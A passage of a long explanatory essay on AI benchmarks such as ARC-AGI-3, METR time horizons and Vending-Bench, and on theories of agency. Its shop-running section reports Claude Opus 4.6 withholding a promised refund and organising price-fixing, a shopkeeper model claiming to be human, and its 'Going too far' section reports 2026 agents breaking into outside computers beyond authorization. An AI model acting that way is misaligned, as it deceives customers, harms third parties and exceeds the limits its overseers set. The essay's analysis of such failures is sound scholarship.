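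ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each score against its cost per task to capture part of what the percentage leaves out. On ARC-AGI-2, the winning entry of 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per task. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 31% at $0.81. It scored 54% at $31 with extra software from the company Poetiq that made it repeatedly check and revise its answers, so the additional 23 points raised the cost about 38-fold. Newer models have since appeared. Cost also mostly measures computation, which Chollet's ratio does not include.

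### Preparing for a hidden test

Hiding the test puzzles stops a model from memorizing their answers, but *ARC Prize 2025* warned of a new form of contamination that can happen even if the puzzles stay hidden. A developer can have a model invent puzzles in the ARC style, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the training data may cover the possible puzzles so densely that few of the hidden ones are unfamiliar. The model's skill would then clearly come from extensive training on similar puzzles.

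ARC Prize's evidence came from testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer. Models receive the grids as numbers from 0 to 9, and the prompt did not mention ARC or colours. Yet the model's reasoning used ARC's colours for two of the numbers, green for 3 and magenta for 6. The model had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC material, which is unsurprising because the puzzles had been public since 2019. This does not show that Google trained it on invented puzzles, and ARC Prize could not tell whether the exposure was deliberate or how much it helped.

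In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Claas Beger and colleagues report a rough test of how much familiarity matters. They replaced the ten digits in public puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "?" and gave the puzzles to GPT-5.2. Its average score over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The digits are arbitrary labels, so replacing them should not affect a solver that has found the right rule, although some symbols may be harder for an LLM to read. Familiarity with the format evidently explains part of the score, but the model still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without it.

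### Right answers from unintended rules

In their main experiment, Beger and colleagues used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple test grids built around 16 ideas such as "inside and outside", and asked each solver for a written rule as well as a finished grid. With digits as input, o3 got up to 77% of the grids right, slightly more than people's 73%. But o3 based about 27% of its correct answers on wrong or unintended rules, compared with about 7% for people.

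Gemini 2.5 Pro's written rule for the puzzle about removing the top and bottom shapes is an example of an unintended solution. It proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for each colour, and removing the first two. This rule fits every example but gives the wrong answer on the test grid. People saw only coloured shapes, without the numbers, so they could hardly have come up with it. This makes the comparison a little unfair to the models, and nobody has tested people on the digits. The researchers also could not classify about 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers.

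When the models got pictures instead of digits, their scores understated how often they found the rule. With programming tools, o3 produced only 29% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40% of them, so it often found the rule and then made a mistake in drawing the grid.

Giving a model more test grids for the same puzzle is another way to check whether it has found the right rule. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program to generate 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. They tested models that anyone can download, which are generally weaker than the leading commercial ones. The best model solved 63.5% of the grids on average, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

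If a model with that average made mistakes at random, with the same chance of error on every puzzle, it would get all ten right only about 1% of the time. So the models probably had a reliable rule for some puzzles and an unreliable one for many others. Mondorf and colleagues also found that the models grouped puzzles internally by operation, such as moving or recolouring, even when the rules were otherwise quite different. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model treats each puzzle as a separate pattern to match.

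### Games without instructions

ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, partly because it thought the grid puzzles had become too easy to prepare for. The new test has 135 original games, of which 25 are public, 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and are designed to work differently.

A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can use at most five keys, an undo button and clicks on individual cells. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and conventions such as green meaning "go". The prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should win, but not what the keys do or what counts as winning. The player has to find this out by experimenting, then use it in later levels that combine the same mechanics in harder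 ways. The test therefore covers learning and some of what people mean by agency.

The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level that a model completes,

level score = (h / a)²

where *a* is the number of actions the model took and *h* is roughly the median number among people who completed the level on their first try. If people needed 10 actions and the model needed 20, it gets 25%, and if it needed 100, it gets 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating people. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last is worth 5/15. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count as actions.

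This formula makes the scores easy to misread. A model that finished every level of every game but took twice as many actions as people would score 25%. A model that finished only the first level of every game, in as many actions as people, would score nearly 7%. The leading models at launch scored between 0.1% and 0.5%, so they had made almost no progress even on levels meant as tutorials.

To set the human baseline, ARC Prize paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games, with ten people on each game, and kept the games that at least two of the ten finished. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported "Humans score 100%" and 0.26% for frontier AI. These figures aren't comparable, because the human one means only that at least one person finished each game. OpenAI later estimated from the official records that the average tester would have scored about 48% on the public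 games under the formula used for models, which is still about a hundred times the models' scores at launch.

### How two leading models failed

ARC Prize examined recordings of GPT-5.5, which scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 0.18%. In the most common failure, which fits Marcus's predictions, a model understood the effect of a move but not the game. In one game, Opus knew by its fourth action that one key rotated a container, and by its sixth that another key dipped it in paint. It never worked out that it should rotate the container and then dip it to copy a target pattern.

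Both models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Frogger and Pong. GPT-5.5 treated a game about combinations of keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, and wasted its actions testing that theory. This resembles the failures on BrainBench, where models answered a more familiar question than the one they were asked.

A model could also win a level without learning why its actions worked. Opus finished the first level of one game in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. That level was easy enough to win anyway, but the next one required pushing shapes into matching outlines, and Opus never recovered from its mistake.

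The two models failed in different ways. Opus tended to settle on a theory early and act on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 more often mentioned the right idea but kept considering others and did not turn it into a plan. The evidence about GPT-5.5 is weaker because its reasoning was not visible in the official test. ARC Prize had to use a separate run that asked for more explanation. Other AI systems did the first pass of the analysis, and a person then checked their findings.

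### How much a model may remember

Some of GPT-5.5's indecision may have come from the test's harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) showed that the harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but once this record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest part. A model that had to work out the game again on every turn would understandably keep returning to theories it had already rejected.

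OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep the reasoning from earlier turns and the other, called compaction, to summarize a long record instead of cutting off its beginning. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that it uses these settings in its own products and trained the model with them, so a test without them measures something that customers never use.

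ARC Prize had explained in its paper that it preferred a bare harness because it wanted to measure the intelligence of the model, not that of the engineers who built software around it. It also wanted to compare all companies' models under identical conditions, and thought that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. On a version of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness that researchers had developed on other public games. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness. ARC Prize concluded that such harnesses do not carry over to new games.

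These are good arguments against a harness that contains strategies for the games, but they have less force against OpenAI's settings, which contain none. The human comparison also favours OpenAI, because ARC Prize's testers had no notebook but could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. OpenAI's own evidence was limited because it used only the public games, which ARC Prize does not accept as a measure of progress.

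ARC Prize got a clearer answer from the hidden games in September, when it tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between turns and uses compaction, as OpenAI had recommended.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
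| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did nearly as well on the lowest setting as on the highest when its memory was intact, but lost more than a third of its best score without it. So the low scores on the Standard harness mostly reflect trouble keeping track of what it had learned, not an inability to learn. That may still be a weakness, since choosing what to write down is part of working through a long task.

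According to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026), OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9% score. That score is the better estimate of what Astra can do in practice. The 62.7% score is fairer for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and it is still far above the 0.5% of six months earlier. ARC Prize now reports both.

### Faster than people, after a long preparation

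On the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to continue to separate people from machines, because even a model that solved a game might need far more exploration.

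This result is a serious problem for the claim that machines can become skilled only through huge amounts of practice at each task. Astra learned unpublished games without instructions, in fewer moves than people needed. But counting moves leaves out what each player had learned beforehand, whereas Chollet's ratio includes all relevant experience and prior knowledge. Astra had been trained on far more text than any person could read, and people, like the professional Frostbite player, start with a lifetime of experience. Nobody knows how to measure these on one scale, so we can't conclude from this result whether Astra or people are more efficient in Chollet's full sense.

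Astra may also have practised on similar games. ARC Prize had warned in its paper that developers could generate many such games for training, and it did not say in its write-up of Astra whether OpenAI had done so. The hidden games were deliberately made different from the public ones, which makes such practice less useful, but a large enough collection of invented games could still cover much of what the hidden games contain.

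Astra cost more per game than the human testers did. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished. But computing prices tend to fall, and a difference in cost is a difference of degree.

ARC Prize called Astra's results a major milestone but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and that it had made clear at the launch that mastering the test would not prove general intelligence. Its reasons are sensible. The games, unlike much of life, have fixed rules, definite goals, and actions that always have the same effect in the same situation.

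Astra's scores undercut some of ARC Prize's earlier claims. In January 2026, *ARC Prize 2025* described machines capable of highly efficient adaptation as "firmly within the realm of science fiction", though it meant adaptation that produces major innovations, which no ARC game requires. It also said that closing the efficiency gap on the grid puzzles would require new scientific ideas. It is unclear whether OpenAI had such an idea or relied mainly on more intensive training, which matters a great deal to the dispute about scale.

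By late November 2026, the weekly rankings reported by IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) included GPT-6.2 Astra and other newer models, so September's scores do not describe the latest systems. Chollet said in 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". ARC Prize has mentioned open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, as possible subjects for its next tests. Most people would find those hard too, so, as with the prize-winning tasks in Marcus's bet, failing them would not show that a machine lacks something ordinary people have.

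## Agent-like behaviour and how it is measured

ARC Prize's games come with almost no instructions, but the prompt still gives a model the goal of winning. Researchers have never agreed on what agency requires, so it is unsettled whether a system that pursues only the goals other people give it counts as an agent. According to *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025), Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings complained in 1995 that "agent" had no single accepted definition. They described a weak notion, in which an agent operates by itself, perceives its environment and responds in time, interacts with other agents, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. A stronger notion adds human-like attributes such as beliefs, intentions and obligations.

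Two other accounts are more useful for distinguishing a difference in kind from one of degree. On the functional account, an agent is anything that behaves as if it were pursuing a goal. The autonomy account also requires an agent to keep itself in existence and have its own standards.

### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

Daniel Dennett contributed most to the functional account. He pointed out that we can predict what something will do from the laws of physics and what we know about its parts, which he called the physical stance. We can also treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires, which he called the intentional stance. Dennett thought we are justified in saying that a system has goals when saying so helps us predict what it will do.

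In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) discuss three examples from Dennett. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, but the assumption that it "wants" to reach the ground does not. With a Go program, a human opponent can predict a good deal by assuming that it wants to win, while a list of its network's numbers would be useless to them. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "turn on the heating when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

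Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. D is the probability of the same behaviour if the system is a device that simply reacts to its surroundings, averaged over the ways it might react. The formula assumes that agents and devices are equally likely before any behaviour is observed.

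One experiment tested whether a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons was better described as an agent or a device. An agent headed for one of the balloons, perhaps with some mistakes, while a device chose each move according to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, its moves were about 940 times as probable for an agent as for a device. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of a device. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away was still classified as an agent, because simple reactions were even less likely to have got it there.

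The result depends on which hypotheses the observer considers. One triangle headed for a balloon, then turned away and went to another. It looked more like a device than an agent until Orseau and colleagues allowed for agents that change goals. Letting any computer program count as a device also causes a problem, because some programs plan towards a goal. Such a program would explain an agent's behaviour almost as well as the agent hypothesis does. Orseau and colleagues accept that their definition is relative to an observer, as Dennett's was.

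### Whether a system would adapt

Behaviour can also fit a goal by accident. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but would not change if the pipe were wider. They propose that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently.

They illustrate this with a mouse on the middle square of three. It can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time and slips to the other side 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

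0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. Now suppose the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slips to the wrong side 75% of the time. The two chances swap, and the mouse should choose left in order to end up on the right. A mouse that has time to learn about the new ice and starts choosing left is an agent by this criterion. A mouse that keeps choosing right had only a habit that used to work.

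Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the thermostat is no longer a borderline case. It is not an agent, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, it would still switch the cooler on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and its design process together as an agent. They say the same about most systems trained by trial and error, because the training process adapts to a changed environment but the finished system usually doesn't.

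LLMs fit this last distinction less well than the systems Kenton and colleagues had in mind. Developers also stop changing a model's weights before people use it, but the model can adapt to what it reads. If a user mentions that two controls have swapped functions, a good model will adjust. GPT-6 Astra worked out what the controls did in ARC Prize's hidden games without being told. By this criterion, a model that adapts like this is an agent even though its weights stay the same. Deep Blue was not an agent, because it would have kept playing ordinary chess after a change in the rules.

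### A score for the mouse

Kenton's criterion gives a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) instead measures the degree of goal-directedness by how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

In their simplest example, a mouse sees cheese on one side of it and goes either towards the cheese or away from it. To predict the mouse, we imagine a cheese-seeker that goes towards the cheese with probability

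p = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

The number β represents how reliably the cheese-seeker pursues its goal. If β is 0, p is 50%, and as β grows, p approaches 100%. We choose the β that best predicts the real mouse, then compute

score = average of log(probability given to the mouse's actual move) − log(1/2)

The 1/2 is the probability that random guessing gives to each of the two moves. Suppose the mouse goes to the cheese 80% of the time. The best β is log 2, or about 0.69, which makes p equal to 80%. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2, or about −0.50. Since log(1/2) is about −0.69, the score is 0.19. The same calculation gives these scores for other mice:

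| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 95% | 0.49 |
| 100% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as far from random.

The score measures the strength of the evidence for a goal, which can be low even when a system performs perfectly. In another experiment, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the area that counted as the goal, and the best possible behaviour got a lower score for pursuing it because more ways of moving would have done well. The choice of what to measure also matters a great deal, because any system that behaves predictably gets the maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to score a language model for goals concerning its own text.

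Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like these that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In one of their cases, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Random movement then looks the same as pursuit of the black hole. This is not a serious problem for MacDermott's score, which would sensibly be zero because the mouse's movements provide no evidence either way.

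Their argument about how finely to describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or just to stop being hungry, and all of these predict the same run. Every experiment that rules out some descriptions leaves finer ones that it can't tell apart, so the mouse may have no exact goal. But an experimenter who only needs to know whether the mouse wants cheese in particular or any food can offer it bread. A test of goal-directedness should therefore specify the goals it compares, and its result applies only to those goals.

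### Agents that keep themselves going

The autonomy account aims to define agency without relying on an observer. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), start from the fact that somebody has to decide where an agent ends and its environment begins. An office worker can decide that a table, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace", but nothing about these objects makes them one thing. If an agent's boundary also depended on an observer, that observer's boundary would depend on another observer, and so on for ever. So an agent must set itself apart from its surroundings, which Barandiaran and colleagues call individuality. A living cell does this by continually making its own membrane and most of the molecules inside it.

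They also require an agent to be a source of activity, which they call interactional asymmetry. This means that the system as a whole controls how it interacts with its environment, even if it does not supply most of the energy. A gliding bird, for example, gets most of its energy from the wind but steers with small movements of its wings. Supplying the energy is also not enough, since the tremors of Parkinson's disease use a person's own energy and are hardly actions.

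Their remaining condition is normativity, which means the agent regulates its activity by norms. Taking in poison is a failure for a cell, whatever anyone thinks, because the poison may destroy the cell. Barandiaran and colleagues think very simple precursors of cells could meet all three conditions, and they do not restrict agency to living things. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran traces agency from these precursors up to human autonomy.

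Other critics of AI have made similar arguments with weaker requirements. Hubert Dreyfus thought that skilled people seldom work out what to do from a stated goal. A carpenter, for example, sees that a nail needs another blow, and Dreyfus thought people see situations this way because they have bodies and needs. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that intelligence has to develop from acting in the world. One of his robots, Herbert, wandered around offices at MIT collecting drinks cans without the kind of central world model that LeCun wants machines to learn. Herbert had a body but did nothing to keep itself in existence, so it would not meet Barandiaran and colleagues' criteria for agency.

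In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguished reckoning, or skilful calculation, from judgement, which requires caring about the world and about whether one's own picture of it is right. A navigation system can calculate a route well, but it does not care whether the bridge on that route is still standing.

Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, draws the most sweeping conclusion, that current methods are extremely unlikely to produce either real agency or general intelligence. He argues that organisms continually make themselves, so they have a basic goal of staying alive that nobody gave them. Even a bacterium swims towards food on its own behalf. But a program's goals always come from outside, even if a developer specifies them only indirectly through training data. Jaeger expects that if anyone creates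 artificial general intelligence, it will come out of a biological laboratory.

The best reason to take this account seriously is that it offers an answer to Rajcic and Søgaard. Self-maintenance gives a system at least one goal that does not depend on the observer. Starving is bad for a mouse however we describe its goals, whereas a chess program is no worse off for losing, which is bad only by a standard that people have supplied.

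*Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models* (2024) concludes that LLMs are not autonomous agents, because they do not produce themselves, do not generate their own norms, and are only partly the source of their interactions, which start with a prompt. It compares an LLM to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs. Developers try to make LLMs more like agents by giving them similar notes, along with tools, plans and ways of checking their own work.

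### The functionalist's reply

A functionalist can grant nearly all of this and deny that it matters for intelligence. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses Kenton's criterion as the basis for what it calls functional agency. To have functional agency, a system must generate actions towards an objective and represent how actions lead to outcomes, but it need not experience acting. Companies that want to predict what their software will do, and people it might harm, need to know about functional agency.

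Jaeger's argument about where goals come from is also weaker than it looks. Natural selection shaped what bacteria pursue, and people get many of their goals from parents, teachers and employers. A doctor whose parents pushed her into medicine can still be committed to curing patients. Jaeger could answer that selection is not a person with purposes and that an organism's goals serve the organism itself. But then his argument would depend on whom the goals serve, not on where they come from.

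People's goals do not always serve their survival, either. Jaeger explains most self-sacrifice in nature by its benefits to relatives, and he treats human suicide as a curious exception. A hunger striker is a harder case because she clearly has a goal, and pursuing it may kill her. Defenders of the autonomy account can reply that only a creature that maintains itself could come to care about anything, including a political cause. Caring may have arisen that way, but this does not rule out goals in things that don't maintain themselves.

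If agency does require self-maintenance, today's models differ from living agents in kind, in the strict sense. People build, power and repair the computers the models run on, and no amount of further training on text would change that. We know this from how the systems work, but we can't infer from it what they will be unable to do. Jaeger inferred that algorithms could not create new ways of representing what they know. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the notation Astra invented for unfamiliar games.

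Behavioural tests can check part of the autonomy account. Experimenters can see whether a system starts tasks without a prompt, corrects itself after a disturbance and keeps to a goal for weeks. But they cannot tell from behaviour alone whether the goal is the system's own or whether the system cares about the result, because a system trained to act as if it cared might behave the same way.

### Whether models use the abilities they have

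A system can fail to reach a goal because it is unable to or because it does not try hard enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could have achieved by making full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (full-ability result − random result)

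In one task, a model was given up to five blocks and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It was not given their heights, which ranged from 5 to 10 cm, but it could measure each block any number of times. Each measurement was typically off by about 10%, and averaging four would halve the error.

Everitt and colleagues first asked each model only to estimate the height of a block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that carefully during the whole task. Two random blocks make a tower 15 cm high on average. If the simulated towers averaged 17 cm and the model's real ones averaged 16 cm, its goal-directedness would be (16 − 15)/(17 − 15), or 0.5. A model that measured badly could still score 1 if its real towers were as tall on average as its simulated ones.

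They tested eight models in March and April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability, while most of the others fell clearly short on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so.

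The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, some of which included random interruptions and actions that went wrong. The order was also similar in a test of whether a model would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but still left it well short of its full ability.

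This does not look like a missing capacity for goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which would conflict with measuring a block ten times. People also weigh a task against the effort it takes. The results are now old and cover few of the methods that matter today. Everitt and colleagues also tried reasoning models, but these often made up the environment's responses, which prevented a systematic test.

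In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a small reasoning model, move through mazes to a goal square with the whole grid visible. Rotating the maze, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal did not significantly affect the model's performance, so it wasn't relying on a familiar layout.

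The researchers then put a locked door in the way, with a key elsewhere in the maze. The model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. Keys are usually worth having in such games, so the model was probably following a habit, much as models do when they recommend walking to the car wash. But it nearly always reached the goal anyway, which a system with only the habit would not have done.

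Arghal and colleagues also found traces of a rough map in the model's internal activity, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. This makes it less likely that its apparent pursuit of the goal was an accident, although the functional account does not require such a map.

### How long a task a model can finish

The best-known measure of progress in AI agents is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives people with the relevant skills a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take. It then has a model attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

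P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and k controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is h, the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. If k were 1, the model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

In METR's table of January 2026, the horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The January table implied that horizons had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, though later estimates of the doubling time by other groups are closer to four months.

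METR considers time horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its task set has too few long tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and researchers need many tasks both shorter and longer than that to estimate it. If a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, they can tell that its horizon is long but not how long, and one more success or failure can change the estimate a great deal. Writing and timing longer tasks is also expensive, because someone has to spend days doing each one.

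A 16-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person 16 hours, and the model may finish them much sooner. It does not mean that an employer could leave the model alone for two working days, because the model would fail half the time and METR's tasks have clearer instructions and scoring than most jobs. Unlike Everitt's measure, the horizon does not separate ability from effort. A model might fail a long task because it could not solve one difficult step or because it stopped checking its work.

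Still, long tasks require a model to remember what it is trying to do, notice when a step has gone wrong and find another way, which short tasks don't. If LLMs could not pursue goals at all, the horizon should have stopped growing at tasks short enough to finish in one go. Its growth from minutes to hours suggests that human and machine agency differ in degree, at least in the functional sense of agency.

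### Running a shop

Business trials last longer still and have no list of steps to complete. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in 2025, a model runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays $2 a day and has to find suppliers, order stock and set prices. None of this is difficult on any one day, so the test mainly measures whether the model can keep it up for months of simulated time.

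Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the first results, ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and goods, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried the same task. The model's runs varied widely, and in the worst one it sold nothing. In one failed run, it expected a delivery too early, decided that the business had collapsed, and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime, which the person would not have done.

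In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. It could search for products, set prices, and ask people to restock the shelves, and employees ordered from it by message. It found suppliers for unusual requests but lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost and ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of drinks worth about $15. It also let customers talk it into discounts, even though nearly all of them were Anthropic employees who qualified for its staff discount. At one point it claimed to be a person and promised to deliver orders in a blazer and tie.

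The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and gave the shopkeeper better tools, including records of its customers and stock. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic credited much of this to procedures, such as making the model check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. A second AI that acted as chief executive was less useful because it approved most requests for lenient treatment. Staff could still talk the shopkeeper into bad ideas, and journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded a similar machine in their office to give its stock away.

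Later models also did better in the simulation. On Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, Gemini 3 Pro finished with about $5,500 in November 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 with about $8,000 in February 2026. Opus got some of its money dishonestly. It told a customer a refund was on its way and then decided not to send it, and it organised price-fixing in a version with several competing machines. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximize its balance.

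In the early failures, the model mostly lost track of the situation or gave in to a customer. Better models with better records had fewer of these failures, which again suggests a difference of degree. The shop also resembles an organism in that it must earn enough to continue. But the model still exists if the shop goes bankrupt, and somebody else chose to open the shop. On the autonomy account, the shop's profits would not make the model an agent, however large they became.

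### Going too far

In 2026, AI agents at more than one company went well beyond what anyone had authorized to achieve the goals of tests, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. On the functional account, this counts as evidence of agency because the agents adapted their actions to reach a goal, in ways the testers had not planned. To apply Kenton's criterion, investigators would ask whether the agents would have left those computers alone if breaking in had not helped them reach the goal.

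The agents' behaviour may also count against their common sense. A person taking a test of computer security would normally understand, without being told, that the test doesn't permit breaking into the examiner's office. A model that doesn't understand such a limit lacks a piece of everyday knowledge or has failed to use it. But a model may recognize that something is forbidden and do it anyway, as people who cheat in exams do, and those people usually have common sense. The agents' behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Investigators could ask the same model in a separate conversation whether the test permits a break-in, and could check whether the reasoning it wrote before acting mentions the limits.

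Everitt and colleagues noted in 2025 that many ethical principles require people to be only partly goal-directed, since ends do not justify every means. Their measure does not reward this restraint, so in a test where breaking in improved the result, a model that could break in but chose not to would score lower than one that did.

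## Whether abilities arrive gradually or at a threshold

The length of the tasks that AI agents can finish has grown fairly steadily, but the best score on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games went from below 1% to above 60% in six months. A sudden change can still be one of degree rather than kind. But if abilities appear abruptly, we can't conclude that one is out of reach because AI has repeatedly failed at it, or that it is coming because AI is steadily improving at other things.

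### The argument that generality is all or nothing

Some AI safety researchers think a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. Their main analogy is Turing completeness, the ability to carry out any calculation that any computer can, given enough time and memory. A simple pocket calculator lacks this ability, and a longer display would not change that.

They think human minds are universal in a similar way. People can form a concept of almost anything, build more abstract concepts out of simple ones (a mass of traders becomes a market), and use those concepts to make plans. Someone who hears the rules of a new game can work out a strategy before playing it. People have limited memories, but they can supplement them with pen and paper, so on this view the remaining limits are only ones of quantity.

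On the same view, an LLM is an enormous collection of ready-made methods with blanks to fill in. If a user tells it that a nonsense word stands for −1, it can do sums with the word, but only because it already has a method for handling variables. Training creates the methods, and the finished model cannot add to them. People who hold this view expect a change of design to eventually supply the missing ability, and they think progress would then be very fast because the new system would start with all the ready-made methods.

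The argument is hard to test, as its supporters admit. A system that had only just become general might use the new ability so seldom that it behaved much like its predecessors. Solving a new problem also proves little, because the problem may resemble old ones. The notation that GPT-6 Astra invented for ARC Prize's games looks like the sort of new concept that LLMs were not expected to form, but a supporter could reply that the model's existing methods already covered such games.

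A better objection is that, even if the analogy holds, the threshold for Turing completeness is very low. Rule 110 is a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours, so the whole rule is a table with eight entries. Given enough room and the right starting pattern, it can carry out any calculation a computer can, though too slowly to be practical. Speed, memory and software account for all the practical differences between Rule 110 and a modern computer, and the first two are plainly matters of degree. If generality is like this, today's models and perhaps many animals have already crossed the threshold, and we can infer little about what they can do from the fact that they have crossed it.

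Supporters answer that universal computation is only a precondition, and that a system crosses the threshold when it has a method of planning that can use any concept it forms. This makes the claim more specific but weakens the analogy. Engineers have run planning programs on universal computers for decades without getting general intelligence, so the proposed method must involve something more, and nobody has described it exactly.

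A smooth change can also end in something that looks like a threshold. Suppose each useful idea a system has leads to r more on average. One idea then leads to a total of 1 + r + r² + … ideas, counting the first. For r below 1, this sum is 1/(1 − r), which is 2 if r is 0.5, 5 if r is 0.8 and 10 if r is 0.9. At r = 1, the sum grows without limit. Steady improvements in r would therefore bring modest gains for a long time, followed by dramatic ones, even though the system worked in the same way throughout.

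### Jumps that depend on the scoring

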